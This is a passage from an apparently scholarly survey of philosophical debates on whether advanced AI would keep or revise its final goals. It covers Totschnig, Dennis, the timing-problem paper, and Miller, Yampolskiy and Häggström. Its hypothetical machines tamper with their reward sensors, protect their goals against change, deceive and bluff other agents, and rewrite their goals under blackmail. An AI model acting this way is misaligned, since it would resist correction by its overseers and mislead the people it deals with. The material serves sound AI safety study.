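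Five steps at 95% and one at 40% would give almost the same result, about 0.31. That seems to fit the argument better, because most of the doubt is about the backward extension to designers and the claim that the outcome would be impartial. The steps also may not be independent. Someone who accepts that coherence settles what an agent's goals are will probably find the later steps more believable too, which would make the overall probability higher than the product.

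Petersen estimated a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He thought this was high enough to affect how people should spend money, because donors were funding AI safety with money that might otherwise have saved people from starvation. He also said that the remaining 70% risk called for great care.

### Petersen in 2020

By 2020 he sounded more worried. In *Machines learning values* he assumes that a superintelligence could have almost any goal and that this is a serious danger. He says he went into the literature sceptical and "came out scared", and that the comfort his earlier chapter offered was "pretty cold". He keeps coherence reasoning and specificationism but drops the argument about predecessors and teleological threads, and he gives no new estimate of the chance that machines will be ethical by default. He now asks how designers could get a machine to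 learn the right values. Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by citing this chapter's point that a machine that changed its goal would probably do less to achieve its current one.

The chapter also describes a danger in letting a machine revise its goals. Petersen calls it "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, in which one adjusts one's desires to suit one's beliefs, as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides that he never wanted them. A machine that learns its utility function may come to favour functions that are easy to satisfy, because its plans will then seem to have a higher expected utility. In the worked example above, cheap metal could bias the machine towards "any clip shape" in this way. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already worked out when a similar problem arises for some agents that learn their values, and described an "indifferent"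 agent that avoids it.

Petersen proposes building one complex goal out of many simple ones. He calls agents with such goals "miktotelic", from Greek words for "blended" and "goal". He starts from a puzzle about frogs. When a frog snaps at a small metal ball, it is hard to say whether it was aiming at a fly or just at a dark moving spot. If it also needed to detect warmth and a buzzing sound before it snapped, we would have more reason to say that it was after flies. Likewise, a machine that gets its reward only from camera images of paperclips could tape a photograph of them over the lens. If its reward also depends on the feel of wire going in and the tinkle of clips landing on a pile, it is more plausible that its goal is to make paperclips.

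The same method might work for happiness. Designers could reward a machine for signs such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs and people's own reports, and penalise it for coercion. In trying to balance all these signals, the machine might infer that a single thing lies behind them and start to investigate what it is, though Petersen stresses that this is only a possibility.

Much would depend on how the designers combined the signals. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. If research, comfort and culture are weighted 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If the weights are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. In reality, Raiffa and his wife scored and weighted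 ten objectives, then spent a week acting as though they had decided, to see how well they slept.

Petersen calls the difficulty of finding the right mixture the "recipe problem". People normally work out a complicated recipe by trial and error, but he doubts that the designers of a superintelligence would get a second try.

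## Whether a fully autonomous machine would revise its final goal

Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher at Universidad Diego Portales in Santiago, Chile, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a machine with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal as that understanding grows. Petersen's machine, by contrast, has to find out what its goal means but never decides to adopt a different one. Totschnig was disputing the claim that an advanced machine's goal would stay stable, which Bostrom and Omohundro had supported with a separate argument from the one for the orthogonality thesis.

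### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can work without human guidance. An assembly-line robot works reliably because people have carefully prepared its surroundings, whereas a self-driving car has to choose its actions in traffic that nobody has arranged. But the car doesn't choose its purpose, which is to drive safely and efficiently to wherever its user wants to go.

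Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "autonomy". The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Kant used it for the capacity to "give oneself the law". An agent has this capacity if it can decide its own ultimate aim or principle, such as the pursuit of knowledge or justice. Totschnig calls this full autonomy. He claims that an artificial agent could have it in principle, but doesn't suggest that anyone could build one today.

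### The finality argument

According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term risks of AI think a rational machine could not be autonomous in Kant's sense. He calls their reasoning the finality argument. It starts from the premise that a rational agent must have a well-defined final goal, because without one it would either do nothing or act arbitrarily.

He gives two versions of the next step. In the first, which is the reasoning behind goal-content integrity, the agent judges a change of goal by its present goal and so decides against it. In the second, only a higher goal could justify changing a final goal, and by definition there isn't one. This second version is close to the dilemma about learning a final goal that Petersen took from Hume.

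The conclusion of both versions is that a rational agent will never change its final goal. Totschnig is arguing against a slightly stronger claim than Bostrom and Omohundro made, since they both listed situations in which an agent would serve its goal better by changing it. This doesn't matter much for his main objection, because he thinks an agent might change its goal for reasons unrelated to serving the old one.

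If the finality argument is right and a machine's final goal never changes, a machine that starts out making paperclips will continue until it has used up the universe, and one that starts out serving humanity will do so forever. Designers therefore have strong reason to try to give the machine the right goal at the beginning.

### Two objections from human experience

People sometimes change what they live for. Totschnig imagines a woman who has given all her energy to a political cause, then abandons it and devotes herself to her family. If people can do this, it isn't obvious why machines couldn't.

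Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom answer that evolution and social life have left people with a jumble of instincts and influences, and that different ones dominate at different times. On this account, the woman had several competing wants whose balance shifted, and she never had a final goal. Engineers can give a machine a single well-defined utility function, and the finality argument would then apply to that machine.

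It also seems intelligent to reconsider one's goals, and we would think a person mad for wanting to turn everything into office supplies. Totschnig quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who suggested in 2017 that greater intelligence might bring a new understanding of reality that shows old goals to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". Bostrom's defence is that a machine need not share human judgements about which goals are sensible, and might value keeping its goal as a form of consistency even if people would call it obstinate.

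Totschnig agrees that nobody should assume machines will think like people. But human intelligence is the only kind we know well, so it is hard to tell which of its features are peculiar to humans and which any intelligence would have. He calls both objections inconclusive and looks for a mistake in the finality argument itself.

### Goals stated in terms of a theory

Totschnig argues that an agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, so when it learns from experience and that picture changes, its understanding of the goal will probably change too. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that what an agent ultimately wants is entirely separate from what it believes. Present-day machines make the assumption look true, because engineers could program a self-driving car to burn its fuel as fast as possible without changing what it knows about roads.

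Petersen had already made this point about the word "paperclip", but he allowed a possible exception for goals that engineers state in exact technical terms. Totschnig thinks there is none. Since 1983, scientists have defined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. To understand that definition, one has to know what light, a vacuum and a second are, and their definitions use further terms. All these definitions depend on scientific theories. If those theories turn out to be wrong or confused, the machine will have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

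Totschnig compares this with receiving an order today that mentions the aether, which physicists once thought carried light, or phlogiston, which chemists once thought escaped from burning things. We could read the order as its writers understood it, and conclude that nobody can carry it out. Or we could ask what they would have meant if they had known what we know, which would involve a good deal of guesswork about their wishes. He points out that lawyers have long argued over a similar choice in interpreting constitutions.

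Suppose a warehouse owner in 1770 had a robot whose goal was to release as little phlogiston as possible, and it lost one point for each kilogram released. Once the robot learns that phlogiston doesn't exist, it could take the goal literally. Every action would then score zero, and the robot would have no preference between guarding the warehouse and burning it down. It could also decide that "releasing phlogiston" had always meant burning, in which case it would lose 100 points for letting 100 kilograms of timber burn. The owner would want the robot to choose the second reading, but the old scoring rule doesn't specify which is correct.

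Bostrom recognized this problem in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Totschnig quotes. He says that a machine might go through something like a scientific revolution and have "ontological crises", discovering that its earlier ways of thinking about values rested on confusions. (Ontology is the study of what exists.) Bostrom wanted a machine to keep essentially the same final value throughout while coming to understand it better, perhaps very differently from its programmers but in a way they would have had reason to welcome. He said it was an open question how to achieve this.

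Totschnig concludes that the finality argument uses "well-defined" in two senses. A rational agent needs a goal definite enough to act on, but the argument treats the goal as perfectly definite and unable to shift. Tegmark had said that a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at a particular time. Totschnig thinks that even such a goal is impossible, because there is no unambiguous way to identify particles, positions and times.

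### Reinterpreting a goal and replacing it

A defender of the finality argument can reply that the machine's goal is still "maximize the number of paperclips", whatever it comes to think a paperclip is. Totschnig accepts that the goal may stay the same in name. But people have believed very different things about the world, and a superhuman machine's beliefs may be stranger than any of them. Since nobody can predict how the machine will understand its instructions, he says that "for all practical purposes" it is deciding its goal for itself.

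That stretches the meaning of full autonomy. Suppose a nurse is told to give a patient whatever medicine the doctor has written down, and she discovers that she has misread the handwriting. She will give a different medicine, but she hasn't chosen a different purpose. Similarly, a machine that finds out what its goal requires, like the one in Bostrom's sealed envelope example, has not given itself a new goal.

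The comparison is less convincing for goals that depend on a false theory, because there may be no fact about what the old goal required. A machine that must choose between several equally good readings of its goal is deciding something its designers left open. But it may choose by asking which reading best fits its old goal. The finality argument allows for that, since it concerns an agent that deliberately gives up its goal for another.

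It is also unclear how far goals would shift. Scientists redefined the metre more than once before 1983, each time keeping its length the same as nearly as they could measure, so a factory that made clips three centimetres long could carry on as before. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", a term from phlogiston theory, and a hospital could still carry out an order to give it to someone. Other ideas from old theories have no such replacement, and no one can now measure the speed of the aether. Totschnig admits that his argument about meaning depends on a speculative judgement about how much a machine's understanding would shift.

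Some machines might not face the problem. A program trained on photographs of paperclips, like the one in the last section, would keep giving the same scores even if the rest of the machine revised its beliefs about physics. Totschnig could answer that such a machine's goal is high scores rather than paperclips, but the machine could still do a great deal of damage in pursuit of those scores.

### Whether a goal needs a ground

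Totschnig's argument about validity is meant to convince readers who doubt that a machine's understanding would shift very far. He calls it "incontrovertible". It has four steps:

1. A machine at or above the human level would be a general intelligence, which understands the world broadly, including its own makeup and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are.
3. A goal gets its authority from a value or principle that it is supposed to further, and without such a ground it is "irrelevant and moot".
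4. So the machine would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid by values that it recognised.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept the first step. The second seems reasonable too, since a machine that understands people would know that they give reasons for their actions.

The third step is true of instrumental goals. Someone who jogs every morning for her health can drop that goal if she stops caring about her health. But an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake. If even a final goal needs a higher value to justify it, that value may need another, and so on, but the justification has to stop at something that needs none. A defender of Bostrom can say that whatever it stops at is the machine's real final goal, and that this goal could be making paperclips.

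Totschnig might answer that values are a different kind of thing from goals. Some philosophers do hold value-based theories, on which the ends an agent has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of the agent's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts these with desire-based theories, using the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a button will do it. On a value-based theory, his desire doesn't give him a reason to start the war. But he may press the button anyway, and a machine could likewise act on a goal that nothing justifies.

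The argument has another gap between its third and fourth steps. A machine can know that people expect goals to have a justification without needing one for its own. A historian can explain exactly why a medieval knight felt bound by his oath without being bound by it herself. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer could understand the justification of goals very well and conclude that its own goal has none. This would change what it does only if it also cared whether its goals were justified. If it does care, Totschnig's conclusion seems likely, but a general understanding of goals doesn't guarantee that it will.

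### Four possible sources of value

In *The problem of superintelligence* (2019), published in *AI & Society*, Totschnig considered four views of where values come from and argued that we should expect a general AI to change its original goal on all of them. He said then that he was only offering considerations that made the finality argument seem implausible. In 2020 he wrote that he now believed he had refuted it.

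On the objectivist view, values are part of the world, and the machine would discover them much as it discovers other facts. On the Kantian view, it would find them through its own reason. If either view is correct, and if what the machine discovers can motivate it to act, there is a fairly clear way it could come to reject its goal of making paperclips. Hume and Kant disagreed about whether moral knowledge can motivate an agent in this way.

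The evolutionary view holds that an agent's values come from its evolution. The case for a machine changing its final goal looks weaker on this view, because the machine's history would include the engineers who made it to produce paperclips. If it looked to its origins for guidance, it might find support for the goal it already had. It might also conclude that its development had given it other values, but it would need some way to decide which parts of its history mattered.

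On the subjectivist view, values come from the agent's own will. A machine that accepted this would know that it was free to choose something other than paperclips or to keep making them. This would leave its goals open, as Danaher said of nihilism, but it wouldn't give the machine a reason to abandon its original goal.

So whether we should expect a machine to change its final goal depends a good deal on which of the four views is right. The views also have different consequences for people. An objective moral truth might require a machine to treat them well, but the subjectivist view doesn't imply that a machine's new goal would be kinder than its old one.

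### Messy minds again

Totschnig also uses the argument about validity to answer the claim that people change their goals only because their minds are messy. He accepts that this is probably true to some extent in some cases, but says people also reorient their lives because they have come to a different view of where value comes from. Suppose a monk leaves his monastery after thirty years because he no longer believes in God. Conflicting wants may be part of the explanation, but he has also changed his mind about what made his way of life worthwhile.

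A follower of Hume can reinterpret this case in the same way as Scrooge's. Perhaps the monk always wanted to devote himself to something real and good, and only learned that the monastery wasn't a way to do it. It is hard to imagine evidence that would decide between the two descriptions, because we can always describe a person's deepest aim vaguely enough that it never changes. But a vaguer aim places fewer limits on what the person will do. If a machine's unchanging goal were only "do what is worthwhile", its designers would have very little control over the machine.

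Dung defends the orthogonality thesis, and one of his two replies to the comparison with humans is that people cannot revise all their goals by thinking about them. They have basic drives, such as the drive to breathe, that remain whatever they conclude. A fear of heights may be a better example, since breathing is partly a reflex and many people have found that they can't argue themselves out of the fear. Human intelligence is as general as any we know of, yet it evidently doesn't let people rewrite every motive. A superintelligence might likewise be unable to change its final goal by reasoning.

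He also says that processes separate from reasoning might determine an agent's goals. A machine built this way could find fault with its goal but be unable to change it through reasoning. This answers the claim that general intelligence must bring full autonomy. It doesn't show that such a separation is common or easy to build, and people's long-term projects at least seem to respond to their beliefs. Together, the two replies show that people's ability to revise some of their goals doesn't establish that a superintelligence must be able to revise its final one.

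A weakness of the claim about messy minds is that it assumes machines will be tidier. Armstrong noted in 2013 that neural networks don't have a utility function that designers can simply write in or replace. If advanced machines come to have competing motives, as people do, their goals might shift for the same reasons. Such a shift would not involve full autonomy, because the machine would not have decided on it.

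### Dennis on imperfect reasoners

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), which *Science and Engineering Ethics* published alongside his paper. She agreed that machines will probably be able to change their utility functions, but mostly for reasons different from his. She found it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid idea of a paperclip, though she added that this didn't prove one couldn't exist.

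Her main point is that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. To predict every result of its actions, a machine would need a model of the world as complex as the world itself. A real machine's model will be imperfect, so the machine may change its utility function by mistake, even if it never chooses an action that it expects to have that effect.

Even a careful maximizer would accept some risk of this. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make 1,000,000 clips with its present software. An upgrade would let it make 1,200,000, but there is a 1% chance that the upgrade will corrupt its goal, in which case it will make only 10,000. The expected number of clips with the upgrade is:

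0.99 × 1,200,000 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,188,100

The machine should install the upgrade. With these numbers, it should do so as long as the risk is below about 17%. After enough upgrades of this kind, the machine's goal might well change, even though it wanted to keep that goal each time.

Dennis also doubts that machines will always try to maximize expected utility. A machine with limited time or memory may settle for an action that is good enough and quick to find. It may prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected value, or follow logical rules that rank some actions above others whatever the reward. She argues that a machine that doesn't simply pick the highest-scoring action might even change its utility function deliberately. That is possible, but these methods don't in themselves give a machine a reason to change its goal. A cautious machine would often have more reason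 than a maximizer to avoid tampering with itself.

In planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, a goal is usually a state of affairs that a system either brings about or doesn't, rather than something to maximize. A planning system could aim for "enough paperclips" and stop once it had them. It need not have a final goal, though Dennis notes that researchers have not agreed on a way for such a system to add new goals of its own.

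These examples support Totschnig's claim that goals can change, but only part of his claim about autonomy. If a faulty upgrade alters a machine's goal, the machine has not given itself a law any more than a person has when a head injury changes her character. Totschnig's claim about autonomy requires the machine to revise its goal because of something it has come to understand.

Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about whether full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She describes a machine whose lower-level goal is to make paperclips and whose higher-level goal is to serve humanity. When it judges that the world has enough clips, it switches to making something more useful. Its highest utility function never changes, so Totschnig would presumably deny that it is fully autonomous, but many people who watched it work would say that it was. The disagreement is partly about what "autonomous"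 means, but the example shows that a machine can be flexible in almost everything it does while its top goal stays fixed.

She also questions whether a machine must acquire its values for itself. Researchers have built or proposed systems in which a separate set of ethical rules can veto an action or make the main program consider other options. She argues that a machine might be both fully autonomous and friendly if designers could state human values accurately and make them permanent, though she doesn't claim that anyone knows how to do this.

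### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler 2025, *Philosophical Studies*) argues that even an agent that reasons perfectly about means may give up its final goal without being irrational. This objection to goal preservation does not rely on imperfect reasoning or on any source of values.

The argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Totschnig's machine revises its goal by exercising something like ends-rationality. Southan and colleagues assume that a superintelligence might have none, as Bostrom's thesis allows. Their reasoning then goes like this:

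1. The instrumental case for keeping a goal relies on means-rationality alone.
2. An agent violates means-rationality when it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
3. Once an agent has abandoned a goal, the goal is no longer its own, so means-rationality doesn't require it to pursue that goal.
4. Any failure that results from abandoning the goal happens after the agent has abandoned it.
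5. So an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, and means-rationality doesn't forbid what it does.

Rhys Southan discussed the argument with readers on the forum LessWrong, in a thread also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. In one example there, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Southan says that she fails to meet her former goal, but never fails to meet a goal she has at the time.

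One objection, which the paper calls the delay objection, is that on Monday, while she still has the goal, Ronya does something that will prevent her from achieving it. Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational for someone to ensure that she will later lack the means to her goal. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time she fails, "it is not the agent's goal".

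A critic in the LessWrong discussion answered with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose her goal and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and pressing the button is necessary to get one. Means-rationality is about whether an agent takes the necessary means, so it doesn't matter that the failure comes later.

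A woman may want her children to finish school and know that she will die before they do. She will have no goals when the last fees fall due, but it would still be foolish of her to give all her money to a swindler today. Southan and colleagues can agree, since she would be giving up her money and not her goal. But it is hard to see why giving up the goal should be different if she can foresee that it would ruin her plans just as surely.

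Another reader, named Petr, suspected that the paper had in mind a myopic agent, one that looks only at the immediate results of its actions. He imagined two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, one of which also switches the machine's goal to making cakes. To see what difference the method of scoring makes, suppose that on the next day the machine would make ten more clips if it kept its goal, or 30 cakes if it switched:

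| How the machine scores its choices | Keep the clip goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Clips made on the first day only | 10 | 10 |
| Clips made on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Each day's output, by the goal the machine has that day | 20 | 40 |

A machine that looks only at the first day has no preference between keeping its goal and switching. One that looks ahead and counts paperclips will keep its goal. A machine that scores each day by whatever goal it will have then (last row) prefers to switch. As one reader pointed out, such a machine would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

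V₀ is the machine's present way of valuing things, Vₜ is the way it will value them at time *t*, and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at that time. With Σ as the sum over all times, a machine that protects its goal maximizes the expected value of Σ V₀(*s*ₜ), while the machine in the last row maximizes that of Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ).

Southan claimed only that an agent that gives up its goal makes no mistake in instrumental reasoning. He agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he did not predict that machines would change their goals. He also denied that his argument assumed myopia or any particular utility function. But Bostrom and Omohundro were describing how an agent with a certain kind of motivation would act. An agent that scores the future by its present values will choose to keep its goal, whether or not giving it up would be irrational.

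Seth Herd, another participant, thought the real disagreement was about what a goal is. He argued that if an agent has a goal but doesn't care whether it comes about, the agent has no desire that would drive it to act, and most people wouldn't call that a goal. Southan agreed that he needed to develop this point. He also admitted that "timing" was no longer a good name for the argument. He had revised the argument after talking to his supervisor but kept the title because he worried that the journal might treat a retitled paper as a new submission.

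Southan and colleagues are right that having a final goal doesn't automatically give an agent a reason to keep it. That depends on whether the agent wants the outcome even in a future where it no longer has the goal. Someone reading a detective story may want very much to know who the murderer is, but if the book bores her tomorrow, she has no reason to regret losing her curiosity. By contrast, she wants her children to be safe even if she stops caring about them. An agent whose goals were all like her curiosity would have little reason to protect those goals.

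One reader thought that advanced machines would probably have goals of the more lasting kind, because people have them, current AI systems seem to have them to some degree, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines without them. Southan found this plausible but replied that it was an argument about likely machines, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro had wanted one that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

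The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had used decision theory to study the question in *Instrumental Divergence*, before the timing paper appeared. Gallow found that even if an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them. This finding is weaker than the claim that a rational agent will never change its goal, but it gives some support to Bostrom's expectation that agents with many different goals would tend to keep them.

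### Neither a paperclip machine nor a genie

Totschnig concludes that people need not fear "a paper clip AI and similar monsters", because a machine intelligent enough to be so dangerous would also reconsider its goal. But they also can't hope for a superhuman machine that stays under their control, like "a genie in a bottle". He thinks both the fear and the hope come from assuming that future machines will be like today's. A self-driving car can keep its goal because it can't learn about anything outside road traffic, but a general AI could learn about anything, including goals.

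He gives the good news much less support than it needs. At the start of his paper he says a general AI "may very well" change its goal, which would be true if only some such machines did. By the end of his argument about validity, he says we can be sure a general AI won't pursue just any goal we give it. He needs something close to this stronger claim to dismiss the fear of a paperclip machine, because even one superintelligence that kept its goal could be a disaster. A machine that didn't care whether its goal was justified, or couldn't change it, might keep making paperclips however much it understood.

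The bad news, that designers cannot count on controlling a machine by choosing its first goal, is easier to defend. They would need to be confident that the machine will keep the goal and go on understanding it as they did. A serious chance of drift would undermine that confidence, even if most machines would keep their goals. Dennis's suggestion of permanent, accurately stated values would restore that confidence, but only if someone found a way to build them in.

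Full autonomy would not make people safe either. Totschnig himself asks how confident we can be that the law a machine gives itself will include respect for human beings. His argument does not show that it will, and a machine that gave up making paperclips could adopt another goal just as bad for people.

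## When changing a goal serves the goal

Totschnig's machine changes its goal because it comes to think the goal lacks a justification. A machine that sees nothing wrong with its goal could also change it, because other agents would then treat the machine in ways that serve the old goal better. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by the economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the mathematician Olle Häggström, works out this possibility in detail, drawing mostly on game theory. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The argument requires the machine to be skilled at finding means to an end, but not to have any moral insight.

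### Revenge as a deterrent

The idea goes back to a 2008 talk in which Omohundro described three situations where an agent would do better by changing its utility function. In one, the function refers to itself by rewarding the agent for the time it spends storing a utility function that always equals zero, so the agent should install that function. In another, part of the function takes up a lot of memory and the agent never expects to use it.

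The third situation, which he credited to Carl Shulman, involves conflict. Retaliating after an attack often does an agent more harm than good, so an enemy may not believe a threat to retaliate. If the agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets the enemy see it, the threat becomes believable and the enemy may not attack.

Omohundro called these "odd cases" and moved on. Bostrom described a more peaceful version in 2012, in which an agent adopts the honouring of its commitments as a final goal and lets others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also mentions this exception. Miller and colleagues think such situations could be very common, and they give three conditions that probably cover most of them:

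1. The machine expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They consider the first condition necessary and sufficient, but think it will usually hold only if the other two do. This is the test behind goal-content integrity, except that changing the goal now also affects what other agents do.

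A referee for the journal objected that the first condition seemed contradictory, because if new behaviour would produce more clips, the machine could adopt that behaviour and keep its goal. Miller and colleagues answered with an example in which a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless your utility function changes. Acting differently won't help, because the villain checks what you want as well as what you do. In the published referee reports on *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, the referee accepted that this case works but doubted that it showed anything general.

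### A promise worth 80 clips

A simple promise gives a less exotic example. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which a woman called Alice first chooses to play Nice or Mean, and the machine then decides whether to give her a reward it has promised for playing Nice. They don't use numbers, but suppose these are the payoffs:

- If Alice plays Nice, the machine gains 100 clips and she loses 10 points.
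- The reward costs the machine 20 clips and gives Alice 30 points.
- If she plays Mean, both get 0.

Both would benefit if the machine kept a promise to compensate Alice, since it would end up with 80 clips and she with 20 points. But once Alice has played Nice, the machine has its 100 clips, and keeping the promise would only reduce that number. She can foresee this, so she plays Mean.

Now suppose the machine rewrites its utility function so that it loses 25 points for breaking its word and still gains one point per clip, and it lets Alice inspect the new function.

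| | Old goal | Goal with a visible penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's score if it pays the reward | 80 | 80 |
| Machine's score if it breaks its promise | 100 | 75 |
| What Alice expects from playing Nice | −10 | 20 |
| Alice's choice | Mean | Nice |
| Clips the machine ends up with | 0 | 80 |

Any penalty above 20 is large enough, and the machine never incurs it. By its original goal, 80 clips are better than none, so a pure paperclip maximizer has good reason to change that goal.

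Once Alice has played Nice, the machine would not delete the penalty, because goal-content integrity now protects the new goal. Under that goal, deleting the penalty and keeping the reward would score 75, while paying would score 80.

Alice also has to believe the change is real. If she thinks the machine will pay only if it has really changed, and she puts the probability of a real change at *q*, she expects 30*q* − 10 from playing Nice, so *q* must be above one third. The machine would do even better by fooling her, because it would then get all 100 clips. Miller and colleagues therefore expect machines to look for ways to prove that a change is genuine, and other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a machine might open its code to inspection, or a group of machines might submit to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else.

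The machine could also commit to a threat. Suppose it can punish Alice for playing Mean, which would take 20 clips from the machine and 30 points from her. If it visibly gives itself a penalty above 20 for failing to carry out this threat, she will play Nice, because losing 10 points is better than losing 30. The machine then gets 100 clips without having to reward her. With these numbers, a machine whose only goal is clips should make itself vindictive rather than trustworthy.

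The machine also wouldn't want to become honest in general. In another of the paper's games, it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. A machine that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the machine loses 100 clips when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, an honest machine loses 50 on average, while a machine that everyone knows might lie loses 10 every time.

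### Other ways to be believed

Miller and colleagues accept that a machine might also keep its word to protect its reputation, which could make changing its goal less valuable. But they point out that a machine that can rewrite itself can cheat now and install an honest utility function later, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation and others will trust it less. Refusing to install such a function may itself look suspicious, much as people would distrust a defendant who turned down a spell that forced her to tell the truth.

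The paper doesn't discuss more ordinary ways of making a commitment in any detail. In the promise game, the machine could hand the reward to a third party in advance, with instructions to give it to Alice if she plays Nice. It would still end up with 80 clips, without changing its goal. Changing the goal is worthwhile only when no simpler commitment would work, which may be common among machines that have no courts or trusted intermediaries.

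Another referee raised a more serious alternative, updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory acts on the policy it would have been best to adopt from the start. Such a machine would pay Alice even after she had played Nice, because machines with a policy of paying get 80 clips and those with a policy of cheating get none. Alice would have to be able to see how the machine makes decisions. The referee thought this alternative might undermine the whole argument, since a machine could adopt the decision theory instead of changing its goal. Miller and colleagues left the issue out of the paper.

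They need a claim about machines that evaluate each choice by its consequences at the time they make it. This is a natural way to design an agent, and the promise game works well for it, but a highly intelligent machine might reason differently.

### The mountain of paperclips

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives an example in which keeping the old goal and only acting differently is not enough. It comes from an exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström in effect repeated Hume's dilemma, replying that a machine that switched for that reason would have had a different final goal all along.

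But he thought a genuine paperclip maximizer might switch under pressure. Suppose a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures it and can read its source code. The captor orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ clips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, and the two machines will preserve ecosystems elsewhere. The paperclip maximizer works out that obeying will lead to more clips, so it rewrites its goal.

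Häggström says this result depends on how the machine makes decisions. It holds under causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects, and under evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Refusing looks disastrous under both. The result seems not to hold under functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may already have examined. A captor who can see that the machine's procedure rejects all blackmail has less reason to threaten it. Häggström doesn't say which theory is right, but thinks the answer may be crucial for predicting what a superintelligence will do.

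The machine adopted the new goal because of the stronger machine's offer, not because the goal sounds kinder than the old one. If the stronger machine had wanted paperclips, it could have turned a guardian of ecosystems into a paperclip maximizer in the same way, by promising to protect a large enough forest.

### Three kinds of surroundings

How far a machine would change its goal depends on the company it keeps. Miller and colleagues distinguish three situations:

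- **A dominant machine** is so much more powerful than everyone else that it needn't care how they treat it. It will probably keep its goal.
- **A machine with a few powerful neighbours** has to take some account of them. It will probably modify its goal, and what it changes will depend on how well it understands the situation.
- **A machine in intense competition** will die if it does slightly worse than its peers. Under certain conditions it will give up almost all of its original goal.

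For the competitive case, they imagine many machines with the same technology and barely enough resources to survive. Each day, random pairs meet and can cooperate only if their utility functions show that they intend to. Let *p* be the share of a machine's utility function devoted to influencing others, with 1 − *p* left for things like paperclips. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, a machine at 0.50 loses out to one at 0.51, and so on until *p* is close to 1. The machines could agree on a limit, but any of them could gain by secretly breaking it.

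Miller and colleagues suggest that the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, but stress that this is only a possibility. For instance, if aggressive machines do well among passive ones but ruin each other, a mixture of the two could persist. A referee pointed out that machines that came to share a goal would find it easier to cooperate, and cooperation would end the competition that had made their goals converge. In the published paper, Miller and colleagues accept this for goals the machines can pursue jointly, but note that machines that each want their own survival will still be rivals.

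In this last case, much of the argument depends on selection. A machine that always keeps its paperclip goal isn't impossible or stupid, but it won't survive.

### Strong and weak orthogonality

Miller and colleagues say their examples conflict with the orthogonality thesis only in a strong form. They define two versions:

- **Strong:** in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
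- **Weak:** for more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

The promise game counts against the strong version because, in that environment, a highly intelligent machine won't keep an unmodified paperclip goal. A dull machine that doesn't understand why Alice distrusts it will keep the goal and get nothing, while a clever one will add the penalty. But if Alice is absent, or the machine is strong enough to take the 100 clips without her help, the clever machine has no reason to change. The example doesn't count against the weak version, which needs only one such environment.

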